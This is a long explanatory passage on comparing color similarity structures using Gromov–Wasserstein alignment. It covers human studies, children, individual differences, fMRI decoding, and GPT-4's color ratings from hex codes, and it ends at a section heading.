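Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ − ε H(Γ),

where H(Γ), the entropy, is larger when the plan spreads its sand more evenly. The number ε controls how much the computer gains by spreading. If ε is too large, the best plan sends a little of every color everywhere and matches nothing. In the three-color example, a completely even spread costs 44/9, but it would beat the correct matching if ε were above about 4.45. With a small ε, the plan is sharper but the computer gets stuck more easily.

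*Entropic Gromov-Wasserstein Distances* (2023) traces this approach to two papers from 2016. According to *Linear-Time Gromov Wasserstein Distances using Low Rank Couplings and Costs* (2021), the algorithm solves a series of ordinary transport problems:

1. It starts from some plan, often a random one.
2. For every possible pairing of one of Ana's colors with one of Ben's, it calculates how badly their relations to other colors would fit, assuming that the other colors go where the current plan sends them.
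3. It treats these misfits as ordinary transport costs and finds the cheapest plan, with the bonus for spreading.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new plan until the plan stops changing.

A single run may end in a poor local minimum, so researchers make many runs with different values of ε and different random starts. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) used 500 values of ε between 0.0001 and 0.1 in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, the published version of their comparison with language models. For their 2025 comparison of people, Kawakita and colleagues used 200 values between 0.02 and 0.2, with a program that chose new values based on earlier results. Oizumi Lab's *Toolbox for Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport (GWTune)*, the software used for these searches, describes such tuning as essential for finding good local minima.

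Both studies then compared the runs by the original objective, without the entropy term, and kept the plan with the lowest value. Neither study used the color labels to choose the plan. Trying hundreds of plans and keeping the one that matched the most labels would be circular, because it would use the correct answers to select the match.

The best plan from 500 runs may still not be the best possible. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Semidefinite Relaxations of the Gromov-Wasserstein Distance*, solve an easier version of the problem that often yields the best possible plan, along with a proof that no other plan is better. Soh notes that such methods require much more computing. *Globally solving the Gromov-Wasserstein problem for point clouds* (2023) presents an algorithm that is guaranteed to approach the best possible plan when the items are points in a Euclidean space. It is intended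 for spaces with few dimensions, so it might suit color, which has about three. The two color studies used the faster method, which has no such guarantee.

### Bringing the labels back

After choosing a plan, researchers use the labels to check it. If Ana's green sends more sand to Ben's green than to any of his other colors, green counts as a match. The matching rate is the share of colors that match. A random plan for 93 colors gets about one right, so the chance level is 1/93, or 1.1 percent. The top-3 and top-5 matching rates are more lenient and count a match if the right color is among the three or five that receive the most sand.

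Kawakita and colleagues interpret the amounts in a plan as probabilities that two colors correspond. But ε also affects how widely the plan spreads these amounts, so the probabilities are not ordinary degrees of confidence.

The matching rate can also change abruptly, because matching a color to a neighboring shade counts as a complete miss, just like matching it to a color on the opposite side of the color space. In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) therefore also count how often an item is matched to one in the right category. They compared human judgments of 1,854 objects with the internal representations of image-processing networks. Networks that had learned only from unlabeled images matched individual objects no better than chance, but matched categories such as animals and vehicles better than chance. The best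 networks, which had learned from images paired with text, matched about 20 percent of the individual objects.

Takahashi and colleagues report the matching rate for the plan with the smallest mismatch between the two similarity structures. They also report the highest rate found in any run, because a limited search may make the first plan unrepresentative. Choosing the highest rate uses the labels, so they compare it with a higher chance level, the best result from 500 random plans. A random one-to-one matching of 93 colors gets one right on average, but the best of 500 usually gets about five right, which is more than 5 percent.

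### The final rotation and mirror images

To show the result as a picture, researchers place one group's color map on top of the other's. Let X and Y be tables of the two groups' embeddings, with one column for each color, and let Γ\* be the chosen plan. The researchers look for the matrix Q that minimizes

‖X − QYΓ\*‖²,

which is the total squared distance between each color in X and the place where Γ\* puts its counterpart, after Q has turned the map. Q must be orthogonal, meaning that it leaves all distances within the map unchanged. The solution comes from a standard procedure, singular value decomposition, which factors X(YΓ\*)ᵀ into three matrices, USVᵀ. The best Q is then UVᵀ.

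Kawakita and colleagues call Q a rotation, but their method also allows reflections, so it can flip a map into its mirror image. The transport plan doesn't distinguish mirror images either, because reflecting a shape leaves all its distances the same. This is a serious defect in some fields. Soubrier, Woollard and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procrustes distances*, give the example of penicillamine, a molecule that treats rheumatoid arthritis in one form and is toxic in the mirror-image form. They designed a version of the distance that also compares signed volumes, which change sign under reflection.

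For color ratings, the alignment should allow reflections because multidimensional scaling can produce a map or its mirror image from the same dissimilarity matrix. The map's handedness therefore gives no information about the ratings. If Ana's map is the mirror image of Ben's, the computer should flip it.

A reflection could still correspond to an inversion. For example, reversing red and green while leaving yellow and blue in place would be a reflection of color space. If this left all the dissimilarities the same, the reversed matching would fit exactly as well as the correct one, as in the triangle with two equal sides. Forbidding reflections in the final step would not rule out the reversed matching, because the computer has already matched the colors by then.

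### When a high correlation hides a mismatch

Kawakita and colleagues simulated pairs of dissimilarity matrices that all had a correlation of about 0.7. Some pairs aligned almost perfectly, while others did no better than chance. In their 2024 paper, Kawakita and colleagues cite a simulation by Masaru Sasaki and others in which even matrices with a correlation of 0.9 matched only by category, not by individual item.

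This can happen when items fall into groups. In the invented ratings below, both people agree that the two reds are alike, the two blues are alike, and reds are very different from blues. They disagree only about which red is slightly closer to which blue.

| Invented ratings | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Crimson–scarlet | 1 | 1 |
| Navy–cobalt | 1 | 1 |
| Crimson–navy | 5 | 6 |
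| Crimson–cobalt | 6 | 5 |
| Scarlet–navy | 6 | 5 |
| Scarlet–cobalt | 5 | 6 |

The correlation is 0.93, almost entirely because of the large gap between reds and blues. But if we exchange crimson and scarlet for one person, the correlation rises to 1 and the cost falls from 0.5 to 0. Alignment therefore selects this exchange, or the equivalent exchange of navy and cobalt, and matches only two of the four colors correctly. Disagreements scattered randomly over thousands of pairs also lower the correlation, but the correct matching may still have a much lower cost than the others, because each color's match depends on its similarities to 92 others.

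Similarity structures in real brains can also be correlated but fail to align. Takeda, Abe and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations*, compared recordings from mice that had seen 118 natural scenes. Each side of the comparison pooled data from several animals. For one pair of visual areas, the matrices had a correlation of 0.77, and 89.4 percent of the scenes matched. For another pair, the correlation was 0.53, but only 2.2 percent matched, close to the chance level of 0.85 percent. Takeda and colleagues do not consider alignment superior to RSA in general. Once the matching rate is at chance, it cannot fall further, but the correlation can still be higher for structures that are moderately alike than for structures with nothing in common.

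### What a failed alignment can mean

Kawakita and colleagues conjecture that two people whose structures cannot be matched exactly must have different experiences. But a low matching rate does not by itself show that the structures differ.

The computer may have missed the best plan, which is the one with the least mismatch between the two structures. Researchers can check by using the labels to calculate the mismatch for the correct matching. If it is lower than the mismatch for the plan the computer found, the search failed. If it is higher, a better search would not recover the correct matching, because the best plan must be some other one.

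Symmetry can also produce a low matching rate, even when the two structures are identical. Suppose two people each arrange twelve hues evenly around a circle. We can turn one circle to any of twelve positions and also flip it over, so 24 matchings preserve every distance. Picking one of these at random would match one hue correctly on average, which is chance level. Takeda and colleagues call a result a shifted mapping when every item has a consistent but wrong counterpart. Symmetry is a likely explanation when the Gromov–Wasserstein cost is very low, several runs end with different plans at nearly the same cost, and the errors follow a regular pattern.

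Noise is most harmful when a structure is nearly symmetrical. Suppose that for both Ana and Ben, green and blue are 4 apart, and turquoise is 2.9 from green and 3.1 from blue. Ana rates these distances accurately, but Ben rates the turquoise distances as 3.1 and 2.9. Exchanging green and blue now gives a mismatch of 0, while the correct matching gives about 0.02, so the alignment swaps the two colors. Errors of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 7 have reduced the matching rate from 100 percent to 33 percent.

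More data reduces the noise. Kawakita and colleagues tried groups of 16, 32, 64 and 128 people, using 75 ratings from each person. Every alignment between groups of people with typical color vision clearly beat chance only when each group had 128 people, or 9,600 ratings. Researchers can test whether noise caused a failed alignment by dividing a group at random and aligning the two halves. If the halves match each other but neither matches another group of the same size, noise alone probably doesn't explain the failure.

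A real difference in structure is then more plausible, though it may lie in the ratings rather than in experience. Exaggerating only the large differences in one person's ratings could change the best matching, although doubling all the ratings would not. The difference may also be small. When Kawakita and colleagues failed to align color-neurotypical with color-atypical people, the matrices still had a correlation of 0.66 in the example they examined closely. They suspect that the alignment failed because reds and greens lie close together for the color-atypical group, even though the overall structures are similar.

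## Do people share one color similarity structure?

The 2025 study by Kawakita and colleagues is the main attempt to find out whether people's color structures match. The researchers recruited only native English speakers, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The general-population group had 488 people, and another 548 said they were color blind. After exclusions, 426 color-neurotypical and 257 color-atypical participants remained.

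Everyone rated the same pairs of colors twice, and Kawakita and colleagues removed people whose two sets of ratings correlated below 0.5, who failed attention checks, or who did not finish. Those who said they were color blind also took a version of the Ishihara test, in which people with typical color vision see a number in a pattern of colored dots. Someone with red-green deficiency should miss the number on 16 of the pictures but see it on another 12, which have shifted colors. A person who read more than 80 percent of the 16 probably wasn't color blind, and one who did badly on the 12 was probably pretending. The criteria for the general-population group did not include this test, so a few of its members may have atypical color vision.

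In each trial, two colored circles appeared together for a quarter of a second on opposite sides of the center of a gray screen. The participant then rated how different they were. The 93 colors make 4,371 pairs, including each color paired with itself. Each color-neurotypical participant judged at most 162 of these pairs, less than 4 percent, and each color-atypical participant judged 81.

No participant rated nearly enough pairs of colors to fill a matrix, so Kawakita and colleagues pooled ratings from 128 people at a time. Each pool had 9,600 ratings, or about two per pair, which probably left around one pair in nine unrated. To fill these gaps, they gave each color 20 coordinates and adjusted them by computer until the distances between colors fit the ratings. A penalty pushed unnecessary coordinates toward zero, and they set its strength by checking how well the distances predicted ratings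 they had held back.

The dissimilarity matrix for each group contains the distances in this map, so its values have to be the same in both directions and satisfy the triangle inequality, even if the original ratings do not. If color similarity has the irregularities that Epping and colleagues reported, this method removes them.

### How well the groups matched

For each comparison, Kawakita and colleagues drew 20 random pairs of groups, with no participant in both groups of a pair, and aligned the two groups in each pair without using labels. They described one pair from each comparison in detail.

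| Groups compared | Correlation, example pair | Matching rate, example pair | Mean matching rate | Mean top-3 rate | Mean top-5 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neurotypical groups | 0.88 | 38% | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Two atypical groups | 0.91 | 59% | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| One of each | 0.66 | 1.1% | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance level | | 1.1% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

On average, aligning two neurotypical groups matched about 47 of the 93 colors exactly. For most of the others, the correct color was among the five most likely matches. A color's relations to other colors were therefore usually enough to locate it at least roughly.

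The high matching rates also show that the average color space is too irregular for an inverted matching to fit as well as the correct one, at least for these 93 colors. Earlier researchers had often mapped color similarity, but according to Kawakita and colleagues, they had not tested whether relations alone could identify the colors.

The 20 repetitions are weaker evidence than 20 separate experiments because they reuse almost all the same people. Each repetition divides 256 of the 257 available atypical participants into two groups of 128. The consistent results show that it doesn't matter how these people are divided, but testing how well the result generalizes would require new participants.

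### Typical and red-green deficient color vision

Noise alone is unlikely to explain the mismatch between neurotypical and atypical groups, because groups of the same size matched well within each population. Symmetry is also unlikely to explain it, because the Gromov–Wasserstein distance was consistently higher between the two populations than within either.

Kawakita and colleagues had found a similar result in their 2024 paper. The alignment between atypical and neurotypical participants matched only 7 of the 93 colors, although the two groups' matrices had a correlation of 0.57. In both papers, they attribute the poor match to the effect of red-green deficiency on the similarity structure.

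However, the two populations in the 2025 study did slightly different tasks. Neurotypical participants saw the circles roughly to the left and right of center and used a scale from 0 to 7. Atypical participants saw them in two of four possible positions and used a scale from −4 to 4 without a zero. Both scales have eight steps, but the second scale's change from negative to positive may encourage people to sort pairs into "similar" and "different" before choosing a number. This could stretch the distances in the middle of the scale. Researchers could measure the effect by giving neurotypical people both versions of the task and aligning the results.

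The task probably does not explain the whole mismatch, because red-green deficiency makes some reds and greens hard to tell apart on any scale. But the task does make the exact matching rate hard to interpret. The rate can also be near chance when only some colors have changed their relations. A change among the reds and greens can make a different overall matching fit best, and that matching may match the blues incorrectly too. The result therefore does not show whether color-atypical people experience blue differently, as Lyre predicts.

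### Why a match between groups is not a match between people

Two large random samples from the same population usually have similar averages, however much its members differ. Suppose half the population rates turquoise as 2 away from green and 4 away from blue, while the other half rates it as 4 away from green and 2 away from blue. Large random groups will all average about 3 for both distances, even though nobody in them rated either distance as 3.

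The color-atypical participants illustrate this. They have different degrees of red-green deficiency, and presumably different forms of it, but random groups of them matched at a rate of 57 percent, slightly better than the 51 percent for neurotypical groups. A rate of 57 percent is thus compatible with differences among the people in each group, and the 51 percent rate is no better evidence that any two neurotypical people share a structure.

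Similarity research often pools judgments from different people. *Food, mammals, & countries*, which provides similarity data, describes pooling as practically unavoidable when there are too many pairs for one person to judge. Comparing random halves of its pooled data gave estimated reliabilities between 0.87 and 0.97. High reliability means that another sample would probably give much the same average, but people within each sample may still disagree.

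Kawakita and colleagues estimate from tests with groups of different sizes that aligning individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings per person, nearly one for every pair of colors. This rough estimate may be too low, because some alignments between groups of 64 people did not clearly beat chance even with 4,800 ratings per group. But one person may use the rating scale more consistently than 64 people do, which would reduce the number of ratings needed.

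Neurotypical participants in the original experiment completed 344 trials in about 40 minutes. At that pace, 4,000 ratings would take almost eight hours. The participants would also need carefully adjusted screens. In the online study everyone used their own computer, so the same color code could produce different light for different people. Averaging over 128 people reduces this problem, but when comparing two individuals, a difference between their screens could be mistaken for a difference in their color vision.

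Kawakita and colleagues planned to collect full sets of ratings from individuals, but they do not appear to have published the results. In August 2026, Hendren and colleagues still cited the 2025 study as their example of how similarity ratings can reveal individual variation, although that study compared groups rather than individuals.

A match between two people's color similarity structures would not settle whether their experiences are the same. Kawakita and colleagues treat a match as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences, and Allen denies that people with the same structure must have the same experiences.

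### Children in Japan and China

All the participants in the 93-color study were native English speakers, so they may have judged similarity partly by the color words they share. Young children are a useful comparison because they are still learning those words. In *Comparing color qualia structures through a similarity task in young children versus adults*, the psychologist Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues, including Tsuchiya, tested children aged 3 to 12 in Japan and 6 to 8 in China, along with Japanese adults. Kyoto University describes the study in *Do you see what I see?* (2025).

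Nine colors make only 36 pairs, or 45 if each color is also paired with itself, so one child can judge them all. The children used a touch screen to choose one of four levels of similarity and did not have to name any colors. Even so, only about half of the 3-year-olds finished the task and gave reliable answers.

Moriguchi and colleagues found that the color structures were quite similar across ages and between the two countries, although children's use of color words changes with age and differs between languages. They concluded that the structure emerges early. Ratings of some color pairs did change with age, which they took as a sign of subtle changes in color categories and in the distinction between warm and cool colors.

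The result makes it less likely that adults agree only because they have mastered the same vocabulary. It does not rule out the influence of language, since most 3-year-olds know some color words and the older children know many. One analysis correlated each child's ratings with the adult average. Like RSA, it assumed that each color for the child corresponds to the same color for adults, so it could not test for an inversion.

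Jenny Bosten and Anna Franklin, who study color vision at the University of Sussex, argue in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age* (2025), a letter in the same journal, that noise may explain the age differences. They simulated each child by choosing a random adult from the study and making the adult's answers less reliable. They replaced 20 percent of the answers with random ones for a simulated 3-year-old, falling to 5 percent for a 12-year-old, and added variation that was greater at younger ages. The simulated children showed the same age trends as the real ones.

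Noise can produce a trend because the scale has only four steps. Suppose everyone sees red and blue as very different, which is 1 on the scale, and a random answer is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. Random answers then average 2.5. A child who answers randomly 20 percent of the time will give an average rating of

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.3.

If random answers fall to 5 percent, the average falls to about 1.08. Red and blue then seem to become less similar as the child grows, though how similar they look to her hasn't changed. For a pair that everyone sees as very similar (4 on the scale), the same drop in random answers raises the average from 3.7 to about 3.93.

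The simulation weakens the claim that color similarities change with age, but it does not show that they stay the same. Real changes and greater noise could both be present. Researchers could separate them by asking each child about the same pairs several times, estimating the noise from the inconsistencies, and checking whether any age trend remains after accounting for it.

The criticism does little to weaken the main conclusion that children's color structures resemble those of adults. The simulation models children as adults who give noisier answers, and this is enough to reproduce the real children's results. If Bosten and Franklin are right, Moriguchi and colleagues may even have underestimated the similarity between children and adults.

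Bosten and Franklin also question whether the study is about qualia. The visual system represents color at many stages, including the light-sensitive cones in the eye, the pathways from the eye to the brain, and several areas of the cortex. A change at any stage could affect how similar two colors seem, and models of early color signals account well for the maps that researchers make from similarity ratings. Bosten and Franklin conclude that similarity tasks cannot isolate the processes specific to qualia. They add that researchers had already mapped color similarities in adults and children, so in their view only the description of the maps as "qualia structures" is new.

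Their argument applies equally to the 93-color study. Red-green deficiency usually begins with the cones, so we would expect atypical people to give different ratings whatever we think about qualia. A structuralist can reply that a structure originating in the eye can still be the structure of experience. If the cones make red and green hard to distinguish, they may also make the experiences more alike. But this reply assumes that the ratings reflect the experiences, which Bosten and Franklin say the task cannot establish.

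Moriguchi's group does not seem to have published a reply. Kawakita and colleagues had already conceded part of the point in their study by describing a measured structure as an approximation that may include concepts and other knowledge as well as experience.

### Differences between individuals

Bosten and Franklin's simulation illustrates a problem with comparing individuals: two noisy sets of ratings can differ even when the people see colors in the same way. One solution is to test whether a person's earlier answers help predict her later ones. Zimnicki and Rogers (2025) used this approach with 58 colors in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*.

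Participants compared three colors at a time, and Clementine Zimnicki and Timothy Rogers used each person's answers to make a separate three-dimensional map of the colors. Each participant's own map predicted judgments that had not been used to make it better than other participants' maps did, and better than CIELAB, the standard color space. Random errors would not give a person's own map this advantage, so this is good evidence that people differ reliably in their color similarity judgments.

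Another benefit of comparing three colors is that people do not have to give numbers, so exaggerating large differences on a rating scale will not make someone seem to have a different color space. These comparisons also resemble the relations that Kleiner thinks we experience directly, in which one color looks more similar to a reference than another does.

A low-dimensional map may also make it more practical to compare individuals. The 58 colors make 1,653 pairs, but a three-dimensional map of them has only 174 coordinates, so a researcher can estimate it without asking about every pair. A three-dimensional map of 93 colors has 279 coordinates. Researchers might therefore be able to align individuals with far fewer than 4,000 judgments, if three dimensions are enough and the answers are fairly consistent.

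The maps fell into two clusters, one with more distinct color categories and one with colors spread more continuously. People in the first cluster may experience sharper boundaries between colors. Or they may experience colors as everyone else does but rely more on names, choosing two greens as most alike because both are called green. Researchers could test the second explanation by having participants repeat an unrelated word during the task, which makes it harder to name the colors silently. If the clusters then disappeared, the difference would probably lie in how people make the judgments.

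Zimnicki and Rogers report that their results are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001 for the comparison with other people's maps), but a p-value does not measure the size of a difference. Two people's maps could have slightly different distances between colors and still align perfectly without labels. Predicting one person's judgments from another's map also assumes that colors with the same label correspond. The study therefore shows that people's structures are not identical, but not whether they differ enough to stop a computer from matching one person's red with another's without labels.

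If both clusters are common, random groups of 128 people will contain similar proportions of each. The groups' averages could then match well even if people from different clusters did not. Researchers could check this by forming groups within each cluster and aligning them across clusters, which would be easier than aligning individuals and more informative than another random division.

### Decoding color from other people's brains

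Scientists can compare people's brain responses to the same color as well as their similarity judgments. In *Large-Scale Color Biases in the Retinotopic Functional Architecture Are Region Specific* (2025), Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels, neuroscientists in Tübingen, used color responses from other people's brains to try to predict which color a person was seeing. They scanned 15 adults with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow.

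Brains differ in shape and in the exact location of their visual areas, so the two researchers needed a way to match them. Dolan (2025), in *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing*, describes how they did it:

1. Each participant watched a black-and-white checkerboard move across the visual field. The scans showed how the brain responded to stimulation in each location.
2. A computer used these responses to find a common space in which activity from different brains could be compared. It had no information about color responses at this stage.
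3. The participants looked at red, green and yellow rings, each at two levels of brightness, while keeping their eyes on a central dot.
4. The computer converted the color responses into the common space and learned to recognize the three colors from everyone except one person.
5. It then predicted which colors the remaining person was seeing.

The predictions were better than chance in early and intermediate visual areas. They worked at least partly because color responses depend on location in the visual field. For example, Technology Networks' *Do We All See Red the Same Way?* reports that in one brain area, the parts responding to the center of vision favored yellow, while those responding to the edges favored red. According to the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *The colors we perceive follow consistent brain codes in all humans*, these patterns differed between brain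 areas but were consistent across people.

Unlike Gromov–Wasserstein alignment, this method compares the activity that each color produces, so it could detect some swaps that leave all the relations between colors the same. If someone's red and green signals had been swapped before they reached the visual cortex, the computer should have tended to confuse red with green in that person's scans. Its success with these participants is some evidence against such a swap in the early visual system.

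This evidence is limited, however. The sample was small, and everyone had normal color vision. The study tested only three colors, none of them blue, and their three pairwise relations are too few to test a rich similarity structure. fMRI also averages activity over millimeters of brain tissue, so it may miss finer patterns. The large-scale patterns might agree partly because human retinas share a layout, with cones packed more densely at the center than at the edges.

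The two researchers do not claim to have compared experiences. Bannert told Dolan that people's color experiences could still differ drastically, because the connection between brain activity and experience might vary from person to person. The connection could not vary if the same kind of brain activity always produced the same experience, but the experiment does not test whether it does.

People with similar brain responses may not judge similarity alike. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) compared brain responses with similarity judgments in eight people who viewed 100 images. Within each person, images that produced more similar brain activity tended to look more similar, but the correlation averaged only about 0.15. People whose brain responses differed more did not tend to differ more in their judgments. Eight people make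 only 28 pairs to compare, and the images varied in much more than color, so a study of color could turn out differently. It would need brain scans and similarity judgments from the same people, with enough colors to map each person's structure separately.

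## Color similarity ratings given by language models

A language model can take much the same similarity test as a person if researchers give it the colors in a form it can process. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) used hex codes in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. They compared their problem to that of explorers on a planet whose inhabitants have vanished, leaving only a huge archive of text, who want to know how much of the inhabitants' perceptual world they can recover from it.

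Marjieh and colleagues used human similarity ratings of 14 colors, each specified by a wavelength of light, that the psychologist Gösta Ekman published in 1954. They converted the wavelengths to hex codes and had three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rate each pair ten times. GPT-4's average ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with the human ratings, and the other two models had correlations above 0.6. GPT-4 also rated a larger set of 23 colors, including new ones between the originals, and multidimensional scaling of these ratings arranged the colors in the familiar color wheel. The correlation covers only the original 14 colors because Ekman's data did not include the added ones.

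Each prompt included the same three human ratings as examples. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 meant completely similar, two shades of orange had a rating of 0.76, while red and a light blue had a rating of 0.02. Marjieh and colleagues included the examples to make the models answer with numbers, but the examples also showed how people had used the scale.

A model might also have memorized Ekman's results, which had been in print for almost seventy years. Marjieh and colleagues tested five other kinds of stimuli. For two of them, musical pitch and spoken consonants, they used new human ratings that the models could not have seen in training. GPT-4's correlations with people were 0.92 for pitch and 0.57 for consonants, about as high as those between random halves of the human ratings (0.90 and 0.46). GPT-4 could therefore predict ratings it had not memorized, at least for sounds.

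### Aligning GPT-4 with people

Kawakita and colleagues adapted this method to their 93 colors, which vary in lightness and saturation as well as hue. Their prompt began, "People described pairs of colors using their hex codes." It then gave two codes and asked for a dissimilarity rating from 0 to 7, where 0–1 meant very similar, 2–3 similar, 4–5 different and 6–7 very different. Human participants had seen the same labels during practice trials. The model could give any number in the range, including fractions, but no explanation. The prompt contained no human ratings as examples.

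GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each rated the full set of pairs five times. The answers could vary between runs because Kawakita and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its output, to 0.7 instead of 0. They averaged the five runs to make one dissimilarity matrix for each model, and averaged the ratings of all 426 color-neurotypical participants to make the human matrix.

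They also calculated two matrices from formulas to check whether the models were simply computing distances in a standard color space. One contains the straight-line distances between the colors' red, green and blue (RGB) values. The other contains differences calculated from CIELAB coordinates with a more elaborate formula, CIEDE2000.

| Compared with color-neurotypical people | Rank correlation | Matching rate |
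|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.30% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.38% |
| Chance level | | 1.1% |

Without labels, GPT-4 matched 85 of the 93 colors and CIELAB matched only 4, although their correlations with the human ratings were similar. With RSA alone, CIELAB would have seemed almost as good a model of human color similarity as GPT-4, and better than GPT-3.5.

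GPT-3.5 matched 11 colors, and many of its errors paired a color with a similar one. However, its exact score is unreliable. In the first version of the study, from August 2023, Kawakita and colleagues reported a rate of 31 percent. They also found that some plans with high matching rates had almost the same Gromov–Wasserstein cost as others with low rates, so a slight change in the data can make a very different plan optimal. GPT-4 did not have this problem, because its plans with the lowest Gromov–Wasserstein cost also had the highest matching rates.

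GPT-4's ratings did not align with those of the color-atypical participants. Only one color matched, which is chance level, although the article gives a correlation of 0.67. This figure may be swapped with the 0.57 given for neurotypical and atypical people, since the 2025 study found a correlation of 0.66 between two such groups.

### Why 91 percent does not make GPT-4 more typical than people

In 2025, Kawakita and colleagues compared groups of color-neurotypical people with one another and matched only 51 percent of the colors on average. The human groups had much noisier data than GPT-4, so this result does not show that GPT-4 has a more typical color space than people do.

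In the 2025 study, each group of 128 people gave about two ratings per pair of colors. The 2024 study averaged ratings from all 426 people, so its matrix of human ratings was less noisy. Also, both sets of ratings are noisy when two small human groups are compared, whereas GPT-4's averaged ratings should contain little random variation.

Suppose the population's average similarity rating for a pair of colors is 4, and a small group's average typically differs from this by 0.5. If the errors are independent, the averages of two such groups typically differ by about 0.7, which is 0.5 times the square root of 2. A machine that always gave the population average would typically differ from each group by only 0.5, so it would tend to match each group better than the groups matched each other, even if it had no color vision.

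The two studies also estimated their matrices differently. In 2024 Kawakita and colleagues averaged the ratings, but in 2025 they fitted coordinates to sparse ratings and used the distances between those coordinates. The studies also used different settings to search for the best plan. The 51 percent is a mean over 20 comparisons, while the 91.4 percent comes from one comparison.

The first version of the study contains a fairer comparison, in which Kawakita and colleagues divided the neurotypical participants into two groups and aligned GPT-4 with each. The matching rate was 86 percent between the two human groups and averaged 80 percent between GPT-4 and each group. The correlations were almost equal, at 0.78 between the human groups and 0.77 between GPT-4 and people. The 6-point gap in matching rates is only five or six colors, so dividing the participants differently might have reduced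 or reversed it.

GPT-4's matching rate rose from 80 to 91.4 percent when Kawakita and colleagues compared the model with all the participants together, as we would expect if noise in the smaller human groups had caused some of the mismatches.

As in the comparisons between human groups, the models' ratings match an average, not any individual's ratings. Running one model repeatedly does not produce a population of models to compare with the human population. Marjieh and colleagues note the same limitation in their study and suggest investigating whether variation in a model's answers resembles differences between individuals.

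### Whose similarities the prompt asks for

In the human experiment, a participant looks at two circles and rates how different they are. The prompt for GPT-4 begins with people describing colors. It doesn't specify whose judgment to give, but a natural way to answer is to predict what people would say. Such predictions suited Kawakita and colleagues, who wanted to know how accurately language models can infer human perceptual representations.

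Predicting people's color ratings does not require having color experiences. Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, could study the published experiments and fill in a dissimilarity matrix for people who see color. Her matrix might match theirs almost perfectly, but it would describe their color experience, not hers. GPT-4's matrix may likewise describe human color similarity well without describing anything GPT-4 experiences.

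Researchers could test how much the result depends on the prompt by asking the same model to answer as someone with red-green color deficiency. If its ratings then aligned with the color-atypical group's, the model would have at least two color similarity structures available, and the prompt would determine which one the researchers found. Calling either one the model's own color space would then be misleading. If the ratings barely changed, there would be more reason to think the model has one stable structure.

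Small changes in a prompt's wording may have little effect on how closely a model's ratings match human judgments. For *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025), researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the similarity of 360 pictures of rocks, using a basic prompt and another that encouraged ratings in the middle of the scale. They made a map from each set of ratings and rotated it to fit a map based on human judgments. For chromaticity, the correlation between positions on the model and human maps was 0.85 with either prompt. For hue on a red–green dimension, it was 0.80 with the basic prompt and 0.79 with the other.

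Both rock prompts asked for similarity, though, and neither changed whose judgment of similarity the model should give. Other changes to a prompt can affect how the model produces its answers. Kawakita and colleagues noted in the first version of their paper that GPT explicitly used RGB or CIELAB with certain prompts. The prompt they chose forbids explanations, so the ratings come with no account of how the model reached them. Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain some of its color ratings, and it referred to hue, brightness and the spectrum. But a model can produce a plausible explanation for a number it reached in some other way.

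### What a hex code gives away

A hex code contains more usable information than a color word. Red (#FF0000) and the orange #FF8000 differ only by 128 units of green, so they are 128 apart in RGB, while red and blue (#0000FF) are about 361 apart. Someone who had never seen a color could work out from these codes, but not from the words "red", "orange" and "blue", that orange is more similar to red than blue is.

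But RGB distance does not match human similarity judgments. It treats pure red, green and blue as equally different because each pair is about 361 apart, like the corners of Lyre's equilateral triangle. Kawakita and colleagues conclude from the low matching rates of RGB and CIELAB that the ratings of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do not simply reflect either color space.

This rules out the two formulas as the researchers applied them, but a modified formula might do better. Color scientists developed CIEDE2000 mainly for small differences, such as those between a batch of paint and the sample it should match, and most pairs of the 93 colors are much further apart. People also have to rate similarity on a scale that ends at 7, so they may give similar ratings to many pairs that have different CIEDE2000 values.

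A fairer test would compress the large CIEDE2000 differences before the alignment. The rank correlation would stay at 0.71, since it depends only on the order of the values, but the matching rate could change a lot, because Gromov–Wasserstein alignment compares their sizes. If the compressed differences also matched most of the colors, GPT-4's result would be less remarkable, since a published formula with a simple correction would do about as well. GPT-4 would still have a slightly higher rank correlation.

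A language model asked to rate the similarity of hex codes might convert each code into a color name and compare the names. Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the hex codes of 330 Munsell chips and asked it to name each one from a list of 15 color words. To compare two sets of names, they used an index that is 1 if both group the chips identically and close to 0 if the groupings are random. GPT-4's English names scored 0.59 against those of British participants, while two human experiments in English, one online and one in a laboratory, scored 0.73 against each other. GPT-4 differed from people in its use of "turquoise", for example, which was its most frequent name for 46 chips, compared with 15 for people.

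GPT-4's color names also depended on the language of the prompt. Russian has separate everyday words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*), and GPT-4 used both when answering in Russian. It applied *siniy* to 18 chips and *goluboy* to 33, while Russian speakers applied *siniy* to 29 and *goluboy* to 26. The color codes were the same in both languages, so GPT-4 could not have been choosing names by a fixed numerical rule that ignored the language.

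However, fifteen names are too few to explain the similarity ratings. If GPT-4 had replaced each of the 93 codes with one of 15 names and rated only the names, colors with the same name would have had identical ratings. No alignment could then have reliably distinguished them, and GPT-4 would not have matched 85 colors. It must have used finer information, either from the numbers in the codes or from more specific descriptions such as "dark grayish blue".

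### Images and published color science in the training data

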